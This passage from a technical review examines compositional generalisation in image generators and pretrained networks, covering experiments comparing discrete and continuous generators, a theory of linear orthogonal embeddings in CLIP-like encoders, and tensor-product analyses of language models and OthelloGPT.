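| Shapes2D, causal model with continuous outputs | 90.2 | 64.1 | 46.9 |
| Shapes2D, causal model with discrete outputs | 86.7 | 38.5 | 6.2 |
| Shapes3D, DiT | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shapes3D, MaskGIT | 95.1 | 67.0 | 30.0 |

Shapes2D is the dataset of circles and triangles. MaskGIT scored 0.7% on it, below the 12.5% expected from guessing each factor at random, so it consistently drew something other than what was requested. Its errors tend to resemble the nearest training images.

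GIVT did far better than MaskGIT on Shapes2D, and replacing GIVT's Gaussian mixtures with MAR's diffusion added only a little more. DiT removes the masking, but that wasn't necessary for the large improvement, which came with the switch from categories to continuous values.

Farid and colleagues also checked whether they had trained MaskGIT badly. They varied its learning rate, depth, batch size and training length, but it always failed on the combination two changes away. Filling in positions in random order, instead of starting with the most confident, lowered its average on new combinations from 39.5% to 28.8%.

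On Shapes3D, they divided ten object colours, three shapes and eight sizes into a larger and a smaller group for each factor. Training contained no spheres in indigo, purple or pink, and none in the two largest sizes. DiT drew all of these missing combinations. Montero and colleagues' decoder, which also received exact factor values, mostly failed to draw a familiar shape in unfamiliar colours. A decoder therefore need not fail on such a pair, although the two tests used different shapes and colours.

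The evidence from photographs is weaker. For CelebA, Farid and colleagues generated 100 faces with the combination two changes away and searched for the real photograph most similar to each. That photograph had the requested combination for 27% of DiT's faces and 21% of MaskGIT's, a gap that chance could easily produce. Scoring with the five nearest photographs separates the models more clearly, at 36% and 16%.

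They also trained two versions of Orbis, a model that continues driving videos, one using DiT and the other MaskGIT, on data without any daytime right turns or night-time left turns. For daytime right turns, the most similar real video showed the correct combination for 47% of DiT's videos and 18% of MaskGIT's. For night-time left turns, the figures were 43% and 14%. However, MaskGIT's videos were also much less realistic on familiar combinations, so part of the gap may be because it was a weaker model overall.

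The cleanest results thus come from computer-generated images with three factors. On Shapes2D, each model trained on only 6,000 images, and the values small, blue and triangle each appeared in just one training combination. MaskGIT scored higher on Shapes3D, where training covered 190 of 240 combinations, which suggests that wider coverage may reduce its disadvantage.

### Storing tokens and predicting them

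In image generation, the tokeniser can use a codebook to store images, and the generator can use it as a list of possible outputs. The arguments for rounding an autoencoder's code mostly concern storage.

Farid and colleagues found that DiT handled new combinations about equally well whether its tokeniser was a VQ-VAE, which is trained with a codebook, or an ordinary VAE. With the VQ-VAE, its accuracy rose more abruptly and depended more on the learning rate. MaskGIT failed with the same kind of tokeniser, so the likely cause is its training target, which is to predict codebook entries.

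The image experiments don't fully separate the effect of a model's inputs from the effect of its outputs. The continuous generators used the VQ-VAE's vectors before they were rounded to codebook entries, while MaskGIT used the entries themselves. Switching from MaskGIT to GIVT therefore changes both what the model receives and what it predicts. The comparison between the two causal models has the same problem.

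A video experiment on CLEVRER-Kubric, a set of simulated videos of moving cubes and spheres, comes closer to testing discrete storage. DiT received the index numbers of the chosen entries, which a learned layer turned into vectors, and it still generalised to the new combinations. A more complete test would give MaskGIT and GIVT the same rounded vectors and change only the loss.

### Coarse and incomplete descriptions

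In the main experiments, the generators received exact values, such as the precise hue of an object. Farid and colleagues then made the descriptions given to DiT less informative. They either replaced the exact values with binary labels, so that every shade of red became "red", or left out each factor with a probability of 10%. With three factors, 27% of the training images lacked at least one value.

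Binary labels made the model less reliable on new combinations, and missing values usually made it fail. It performed worst when the two were combined. A typical error was drawing a large red triangle when the request specified a large blue one.

A likely reason is that every triangle in training was large and red. When the description omits the colour, the model can still infer red from the word "triangle", so training rewards it for linking the two. When the description is complete, the model doesn't need this link.

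Ordinary text prompts are coarse and incomplete. Farid and colleagues tested such prompts by passing descriptions through CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

| Model and description | Training combinations | One change | Two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT, exact values | 97.3 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
| DiT, text | 74.2 | 71.4 | 48.4 |
| DiT, text with factors missing | 76.6 | 62.5 | 1.6 |
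| MaskGIT, text | 84.1 | 52.0 | 1.6 |
| MaskGIT, text with factors missing | 85.2 | 19.9 | 0.3 |

When the training descriptions left out some factors, DiT's accuracy on the hardest combination fell to about MaskGIT's level. Continuous outputs are therefore not enough for compositional generalisation if the descriptions are incomplete. DiT's accuracy with text also fell on familiar combinations, so part of the loss may come from how CLIP encodes the words.

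### Adding a continuous loss to MaskGIT

MaskGIT needs fewer steps than DiT to generate an image, so Farid and colleagues tried to improve it while keeping its discrete tokens. They added a second training loss based on the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), in which a network predicts its own internal vectors instead of pixels or tokens.

At selected layers, a small extra network takes MaskGIT's internal vectors for some image blocks and predicts the vectors for other blocks. A slowly updated copy of MaskGIT provides the target vectors. The squared distance between the predicted and target vectors is added to the usual loss with a weight of 0.6. MaskGIT still learns to choose codebook entries, but its internal vectors now also have a continuous target.

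This improved results on new combinations in Shapes2D and the videos, but MaskGIT still did worse than the continuous models. On the videos, accuracy on the combination two changes away was 28% with the loss at one layer, 56% at three and 47% at four. These are the best scores from any point in training, so they probably overstate what a user would get. In CelebA, the nearest photograph had the right combination for 31% of faces, up from 21%.

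Farid and colleagues also looked for neurons that mattered for one factor and switched them off. In MaskGIT with the extra loss, switching off the colour neurons lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points on combinations that differed in colour and by 5 on those that differed in shape. Switching off the shape neurons lowered it by 6 and 41 points. In the ordinary MaskGIT, all four drops were between 14 and 18 points, which suggests that the same neurons handled both factors. The ordinary model's drops can't come from the hardest combination in Shapes2D, where its accuracy was only 0.7% to begin with.

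### Why predicting categories might hurt

Farid and colleagues speculate that the gradients of a continuous loss make it easier for a network to keep the factors in separate parts of its internal vectors. With a loss that strongly favours the correct category, the network may lose this separation between input and output, even when the description lists every factor. The JEPA results fit this idea, but the researchers say current tools for analysing networks aren't precise enough to confirm it.

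They also connect their results to proofs that certain models generalise to new combinations of factors. The proofs assume that the image changes smoothly with the factors, which suits continuous outputs better than categorical ones. The proofs don't show that a model with categorical outputs must fail, and the networks in the experiments don't meet all of the assumptions.

Another possible cause is that the held-out images need tokens that never occur in training. If every triangle in training is red, the codebook entry for a patch with a slanted blue edge may never be a training target, and MaskGIT would then learn to give it a low probability everywhere. A continuous generator has no separate output for each entry, so it could still produce the right vector by combining what it learned about edges and colours. Counting how often the needed entries occur in training would test this.

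### Limits of continuous generators

Later studies found that continuous generators also fail on many new combinations. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained DiT models directly on pixels, with explicit values for each factor. They varied the share of possible combinations used in training, always including every factor value, and measured accuracy on the combinations left out.

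| Factors combined | Factor scored | 25% of combinations in training | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Shape | 93.2 | 98.0 | 100 |
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9 | 54.6 | 100 |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 5.6 | 73.8 | 100 |
| Size and shape | Size | 26.2 | 50.5 | 72.3 |
| Shape and number of objects | Shape | 13.3 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

In the second row, the position was correct 97.6% of the time even with the lowest coverage. The model usually put the wrong shape in the right place, like the autoencoders that couldn't draw a square on the right. Unlike in those experiments, training on more combinations solved the problem, but training on more images of the same combinations gave no consistent gain. In the last row, many generated objects touched one another, and the scoring program counted touching objects as one.

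Farid and colleagues' high scores may partly reflect their choice of colour, shape and size as factors. Liang and colleagues' spot generators also had continuous outputs, but they failed when the factors were two coordinates.

Scenes with several objects are harder still. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on ten-by-ten tables of combinations, such as ten colours paired with ten numbers of spheres. They held out between one and eight of the ten diagonals in each table, so every colour and number still occurred in training. Accuracy on the missing combinations fell as they held out more diagonals, even with 100,000 training images. Models did best on the colours of a sphere and a cube, less well on counting, and worst on the relative positions of objects.

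Jeong and colleagues point out that earlier successes used single objects with continuous descriptions. Their own descriptions named only categories, so their results agree with Farid and colleagues' finding that coarse descriptions hurt. The experiment doesn't show how much of the failure comes from the descriptions and how much from the extra objects.

### Discrete generators with separate conditions

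Evidence from larger text-to-image models also favours continuous tokens. *Fluid* (2024) compared generators of different sizes that used discrete or continuous tokens. Models that filled in continuous tokens in random order kept improving as they grew and scored best on image quality and on following prompts. Models that produced discrete tokens in a fixed order stopped improving at around a billion parameters. But *Fluid* didn't control which combinations occurred in training, so the comparison can't isolate compositional generalisation.

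A discrete generator can still combine conditions well if the sampling procedure does the combining. In Stirling, Willcocks and colleagues (2026), *Controllable Image Generation with Composed Parallel Token Prediction*, a model similar to MaskGIT predicts each token several times, once without a description and once for each condition separately. The procedure multiplies the predictions:

P(token | all conditions) ∝ P(token) · ∏ᵢ P(token | conditionᵢ) / P(token)

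Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 with no condition, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 given the first condition, and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 given the second. Multiplying each token's two conditional probabilities and dividing by its unconditional probability gives 1.0, 0.1 and 0.125, which become 82%, 8% and 10% after rescaling. The first token becomes the most likely because both conditions raise its probability.

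On images of objects at three requested positions, this method had an error rate of 5.0%, against 68.6% for a continuous diffusion model that combined its predictions in a similar way. It also drew scenes with six to eight objects after training on scenes with at most five. But when asked for three relations between objects, it failed 85.7% of the time. The two systems differ in much more than their outputs, and Stirling and colleagues show the larger scenes only as examples. Their result contradicts the broad claim that generators with categorical outputs can't combine conditions, but it doesn't account for MaskGIT's failures in a matched comparison.

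The method also assumes that the conditions are independent once the image is known. This is reasonable for separate positions, since each condition affects a different part of the picture. The method would probably help less with Shapes2D, where "triangle" alone predicts only red tokens and "blue" alone predicts only circles, so the two predictions may share few tokens that belong to a blue triangle.

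## Structure inside pretrained networks that were given no symbols

Most of the models so far either had a compositional format built in or learned from images whose factors the researchers controlled. Large pretrained networks have no slots or codebook, and they learn from web images or text. Two studies from 2026 looked for compositional structure inside them. One found some in image encoders, and the other found much clearer structure in language models, though only in tasks made of words, letters, numbers and code.

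In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) begin with theory, asking what an image encoder's embeddings, the vectors it outputs for whole images, must look like for linear readouts to recognise new combinations. There is one readout for each concept, the paper's word for a factor of variation. This setup covers CLIP when people use it as a classifier. CLIP's text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" into a vector, and the score for "cat" is a sum of the numbers in the image's embedding, weighted by the numbers in that vector.

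### Three requirements for the readouts

Uselis and colleagues set three requirements. Divisibility means the readouts can express every combination. For example, some point in the embedding space must make the size readout output "small", the colour readout "blue" and the shape readout "cube". Transferability means readouts trained on only some of the combinations classify all of them correctly. Stability means readouts trained on different sets of combinations give every image the same probabilities.

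The last two requirements apply to every training set of a permitted kind. With k concepts of two values each, there are 2ᵏ combinations. The theory permits training on any 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 of them, which is just over half, or on one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. With ten concepts, that means 513 or 11 of the 1,024 combinations.

If gradient descent trains the readouts with the usual cross-entropy loss, and all three requirements hold, then the embedding z of every combination c must be a sum with one vector for each concept:

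z(c) = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + uₖ(cₖ)

Here u₁(c₁) is the vector for the value that the first concept takes. The difference between a concept's two vectors must also be perpendicular to the corresponding difference for every other concept. If the first concept is colour and the second is shape, the step from red to blue is perpendicular to the step from cube to sphere.

### The fourth corner

With two concepts, both kinds of permitted training set contain three of the four combinations. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, with the red cube at (0, 0), the blue cube at (2, 0) and the red sphere at (0, 1). The theorem then determines the blue sphere's embedding.

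Gradient descent on this loss converges to the boundary farthest from the examples on both sides. This boundary crosses the shortest line between the two groups at its midpoint, at a right angle. When the blue sphere is missing from training, the shortest line from the blue cube to the red objects ends at the red cube, so the colour boundary lies where the first number is 1.

Stability requires the same boundary whichever of the four objects is missing. Uselis and colleagues prove that this is possible only if the shortest line always joins two objects that differ in colour alone. The step from red to blue must then be the same for spheres as for cubes:

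blue sphere = red sphere + blue cube − red cube = (0, 1) + (2, 0) − (0, 0) = (2, 1)

The table shows what happens at this position and at two others.

| Position of the blue sphere | Readouts trained on three of the four objects |
|---|---|
| (2, 1) | Always correct, with the same boundaries every time |
| (2.2, 1) | Always correct, but the colour boundary is at 1 without the blue sphere and at 1.1 without the blue cube |
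| (3, 1) | Without the red sphere in training, the shape readout classifies the red sphere as a cube |

The right angle between the colour and shape steps matters too. If the red sphere is at (1, 1) and the blue sphere at (3, 1), the step from red to blue is still the same for both shapes, but the four objects form a slanted parallelogram. Training without the blue cube then puts the colour boundary where the first number is 2, on the blue cube.

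The same sum applies when concepts have more than two values. For example, twenty vectors, one for each of ten colours and ten shapes, are enough to build the embeddings of all 100 combinations. The converse also holds for concepts with two values, and embeddings with this structure are enough for readouts to transfer and stay stable.

Montero and colleagues found that encoders put the codes of unseen combinations in the wrong place. The theorem defines the right place for a linear readout but doesn't show how an encoder could learn to put a new image's code there.

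### What the theorem assumes

The word "requires" in the paper's title depends heavily on stability, the assumption that readouts don't change with the training set. Uselis and colleagues construct embeddings that linear readouts classify perfectly but that are far from sums of concept vectors. In one example, the sums explain only 32% of the variance. The blue sphere at (2.2, 1) is a milder case, which every readout also classifies correctly. The sum structure is therefore necessary only if the readouts are also stable, and Uselis and colleagues call exact stability an idealisation.

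The theorem also assumes that the encoder is fixed, that each concept has two values, and that each combination has a single embedding. Real encoders train once on one dataset, and many images share the same combination of concepts. The written proof uses the small training sets, which for two concepts are the same as the larger ones.

A rotation turns a superposed code with perpendicular directions into one with slots, so the result does not favour slots over superposition. The theorem also doesn't restrict how the values of one concept relate to each other. Red, orange and yellow could lie on a continuous line, so the structure doesn't depend on discrete values.

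Uselis and colleagues also show that an embedding needs at least k numbers to tell apart all combinations of k concepts, however many values each concept has. Two numbers are too few for three concepts with two values each, for example, because there are eight combinations and three lines can divide a plane into at most seven regions. In their experiments with synthetic data, training with ordinary cross-entropy came closest to this minimum, while training with a separate yes-or-no loss for each value typically needed about 2k numbers.

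The embedding needs more dimensions if every readout must give one fixed score to a matching value and another fixed score to all other values. For k concepts with n values each, it then needs at least 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions. Six concepts with ten values each need at least 55 dimensions, compared with a minimum of six without this requirement.

### Measurements in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

Uselis and colleagues then measured how closely existing encoders match the theory, including CLIP and SigLIP, which learn by matching images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. The test images came from dSprites with added colours, MPI3D, and PUG-Animal, a set of computer-generated images of animals in different surroundings.

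They estimated the vector for each concept by averaging the embeddings of all images with that concept, such as all red images for "red". Then, for each image, they added the vectors for its concepts, and they measured how much of the variation in the embeddings these sums explained. Before computing this score, they kept only the part of the embedding that the readouts use and rescaled it so that every direction varied equally. Without rescaling, a single strong concept can inflate the score. In one constructed example, embeddings with no information about one of their two concepts scored 0.991 before rescaling and 0.564 after it.

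| Measure | Pretrained encoders | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by the sums (R²) | 0.4–0.6 | 0.12–0.42 |
| Similarity between directions of different concepts | 0.09–0.12 | 0.32 |

The similarity is the average absolute cosine between two directions, so 0 means perpendicular. The pretrained encoders averaged about 0.54 within a single concept. Directions for different concepts were much closer to perpendicular, but not as close as unrelated random directions would be. For those, Smolensky's formula gives about 0.03 in embeddings of 768 numbers, a typical size for these models.

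The sums leave roughly half of the variation unexplained. Uselis and colleagues found no simple structure in the remainder, which was spread over many directions.

They next checked whether this structure correlates with better generalisation. For each dataset, they trained the readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. Encoders whose embeddings were closer to a sum had higher accuracy on all three datasets, and the untrained network was lowest on both measures. When the readouts were trained on more of the combinations, many models neared perfect accuracy on dSprites and MPI3D, and the relationship weakened.

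This test is mild for the same reason as other random splits. The dSprites version has 180,000 combinations, so a 10% sample still contains about 180 images of any given colour at any given horizontal position. Uselis and colleagues repeated the test with as little as 0.1% of the combinations, or about 180 images in all, and the correlation persisted. But only the readouts were trained on a restricted set. The encoders had already been trained on huge collections of images, so the test can't show how an encoder handles a combination missing from its own training data. The encoders also differ in size and training data, and more of either could improve both the structure and the accuracy.

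The same correlation appeared in a further test, which used images of unusual adjective-noun pairings from the ImageNet-AO dataset and took its readouts from the text encoder. The dataset was released after the CLIP models, so many of its pairings were probably rare in the models' training captions.

The encoders also kept the values of some concepts in order. In one CLIP-type model, the vectors for the six sizes in dSprites lay almost along a line, and those for its rotations formed a smooth curve in two dimensions. Categorical concepts, such as the type of animal, took up more dimensions. The learned code therefore gives each concept its own directions but represents size as a quantity rather than a set of unrelated symbols.

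### Binding properties to objects

A sum of concept vectors works for a picture of one object, but it can't distinguish a red cube next to a blue sphere from a blue cube next to a red sphere. A plain sum of tensor products has the same limitation. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their lists of concepts don't record which property belongs to which object.

*Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes how CLIP may confuse "a bulb in the grass" with "grass in a bulb", attach an adjective to the wrong noun, or fall back on a common pairing instead of the one in the caption. Researchers often compare CLIP to a bag of words, a representation that records which words occur but not their order.

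Tests of this weakness pair the correct caption with a slightly wrong one. For a picture of a black dog and a white cat, the wrong caption might swap the colours, replace "dog" with "horse", or add a hat that isn't there. The model should score the correct caption higher.

Chen and colleagues trace the problem to CLIP's training objective, which pulls the embeddings of an image and its caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. They prove, under assumptions about how images and captions are generated, that a text encoder can fully optimise this objective and still give the same output when two words are swapped.

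Intuitively, an encoder without binding could satisfy CLIP's training objective because captions in a training batch usually describe quite different scenes. If the wrong captions mention a beach, a car and a birthday cake, the words "black", "dog", "white" and "cat" are enough to pick the right one, whatever their order. This suggests training with wrong captions that combine the same words differently, and Chen and colleagues also recommend better wrong captions for this purpose. The proof does not show that CLIP has learned exactly such an encoder.

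CLIP's separate encoders may also retain the information. Uselis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh that observed binding within images or within text alone, even though CLIP behaves like a bag of words when it matches images with text. If so, part of the failure lies in how CLIP compares images with captions, and a different readout might recover which colour belongs to which object.

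### Fitting a tensor product to a network

Sentences pose the same problem, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues tested whether language networks solve it with tensor products that nobody built into them. None of their experiments used images.

Their method, DISCOVER, works in four steps. Take a network that reads the letters Q, M, Z and writes them in reverse.

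1. The researchers choose fillers and roles. Here the fillers are the letters, and each role is a letter's position counted from both ends of the list.
2. DISCOVER gives every filler and every role a vector, and computes W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b for each list. W is a matrix that reshapes the sum of tensor products to the size of the network's own vector, and b is a constant vector.
3. Training adjusts f, r, W and b until the result is as close as possible to the vector that the network produces for the same list.
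4. The researchers put the fitted vector in place of the network's own and let the rest of the network write the answer.

If the output is still correct, the formula has captured the information in the vector that the network uses. The formula can fail this test because it is much more restrictive than a neural network. For example, a formula that used only positions counted from the left fit the reversing network poorly.

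McCoy and colleagues trained four types of small network to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters, with ten runs of each. With positions counted from both ends, the fitted vectors produced the right output at least 97.3% of the time on average in all twelve settings, and over 99% in eleven of them. Treating the list as a bag of letters failed on these tasks, but it fitted well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant. So the networks encoded positions when the task needed them.

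The scheme with 21 roles did better than one with 729, which defined each letter's role by its two neighbours, so a larger number of roles doesn't explain the good fits.

### Seven language models

McCoy and colleagues studied seven language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They took the vector that each model computes for the full stop at the end of a sentence or list, and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding words from that vector alone. The share of exact reconstructions was 100% for sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", usually above 85% for lists of nouns, and usually above 50% for more complicated sentences.

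Given the fitted tensor products with subject, verb and object as roles, the decoder reconstructed every simple sentence correctly. For the complicated sentences, a word's position counted from both ends of the sentence fitted much better than its grammatical function, which suggests that these vectors mostly store word order.

The decoder did better on the complicated sentences with the fitted vectors than with the real ones it had trained on. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, accuracy rose from 71% to 96%. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors are noisy versions of a cleaner symbolic structure. But DISCOVER builds its vector from the true sentence, so it can also restore words missing from the language model's vector. The improvement shows that the decoder relies on a code of this form, but it is weaker evidence that noise explains the whole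 difference.

A decoder trained afterwards might also use information that the language model ignores. McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced GPT-OSS's vectors for every word of the varying input, in every layer, while it solved six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three kinds of sentence rewriting. GPT-OSS remained nearly as accurate as before. The largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

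This required much more detailed roles. In the best scheme, each word's vector encoded that word and all earlier ones, and each role combined the positions of two words, such as "subject noun, as stored at the object's adjective". The researchers wrote a program for each task to assign these roles, so DISCOVER started from a correct analysis of the input. The result shows that tensor products can describe the finished vectors, but it doesn't explain how GPT-OSS identifies a noun as the subject.

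### Editing the vectors

If the vector for a list is a sum of tensor products, subtracting the part for "Z in third place" and adding the part for "U in third place" should turn the vector for Q, M, Z into the vector for Q, M, U. McCoy and colleagues made such edits in GPT-OSS and checked whether the model answered as if the input had changed.

| Edit | Outputs that changed as intended |
|---|---|
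| Change one number in a sum | 97.8% |
| Swap the positions of two numbers in a sum | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Average over all 31 kinds of edit | 90.3% |

In the first kind of edit, changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34. These edits are stronger evidence than the fits, because they show that GPT-OSS uses the parts that DISCOVER identified.

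Editing only the changed word's vector still worked almost as well for replacing one word with another, but worked much less often for moving a word to a new role. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly in that word's own vector, and to spread information about structure over the vectors of several words.

### Compositional codes without compositional generalisation

A network could pass all these tests by storing "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated items. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues fitted DISCOVER again without certain pairs, such as the letter C in third place, and tested it on inputs that contained them. If the network stored pairs as unrelated items, DISCOVER could place the letters from the omitted pairs only by chance, which for three letters would be right one time in six.

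DISCOVER scored well above this level for all the networks except a small Transformer trained on interleaving and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. The networks therefore combine fillers and roles in a regular way, instead of learning each pair separately.

The missing pairs were withheld only from DISCOVER's training. The networks had already been trained on all of them, so the experiment tests how regular their codes are, not how they handle new pairs. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may generalise poorly because they develop compositional codes only for combinations they were trained on. This explanation remains possible, and they leave it to future work.

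It would also explain why image encoders can have some compositional structure on ordinary combinations and still misplace a square on the right. One could test this by training an image encoder without one pairing and measuring how far that pairing's embedding lands from the fourth corner of the parallelogram.

### Directions that share parts

Many researchers describe a network's internal representations as separate directions, one for each fact. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) tested whether such directions share common parts. They studied OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Earlier work had shown that a linear readout can still recover the whole board from its vectors.

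The linear readout needs 192 directions, one for each of the 64 squares in each of three states: empty, held by the player to move, or held by the opponent. Lee and colleagues trained a readout with one vector for each square and one for each state, combined by a tensor product. With 52 numbers per square and two per state, it also reached 99% accuracy, using 57.5% as many parameters. Compressing the linear readout to the same size by a standard method that doesn't separate squares from states gave only 85% accuracy.

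The vectors for the squares reflected the layout of the board. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were its neighbours on the board, far more than in two control experiments. Changing a square's state inside the network also changed which moves the network treated as legal, with almost no errors.

A board resembles a scene more than a sentence does, since the network must keep track of which colour is in which place. But Lee and colleagues note that their readout shows only that the directions can be divided into squares and states, and they don't claim that OthelloGPT itself uses tensor products. They also had to know in advance that the structure consisted of squares and states.

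### Two readings of the evidence

McCoy and colleagues argue that symbolic structure matters for intelligent behaviour because networks develop it even when nobody builds it in. An engineer could conclude from the same evidence that symbols can be left out, since training supplies them. These conclusions are compatible because the first is about what a good representation looks like and the second is about how to obtain one.

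Neither reading shows which layout is best. Holographic representations and the other main vector symbolic codes are special cases of the formula DISCOVER fits, and so is concatenation, as Smolensky showed. A good fit therefore can't show whether a network keeps its parts in slots or superposes them. The results also provide little evidence about discrete values, because the fillers were words, letters and numbers, which already come from a finite list. McCoy and colleagues note that tensor products can also have continuous fillers, but haven't tested this.

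The researchers place themselves between the two sides of the old dispute. In their view, which Smolensky proposed in 1988, networks approximate a symbol system but never exactly become one. The edits succeeded 90% of the time, which fits this view, but the failures could also mean that the researchers chose slightly wrong roles.

The case for leaving symbols out is weaker for images than for language. Language and code, unlike pixels, already consist of discrete symbols arranged by rules, and McCoy and colleagues accept that the structure may emerge only because symbolic systems produced the training data. The image encoders had only part of the structure that the theory describes, and CLIP still mixes up which property belongs to which object.

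Language models are trained on far more text than a child hears, and McCoy and colleagues say that learning human-like abilities from a human amount of experience might require a built-in tendency towards symbols. Built-in slots or codebooks could therefore help a model that has few images to learn from, even if a very large network can work without them.
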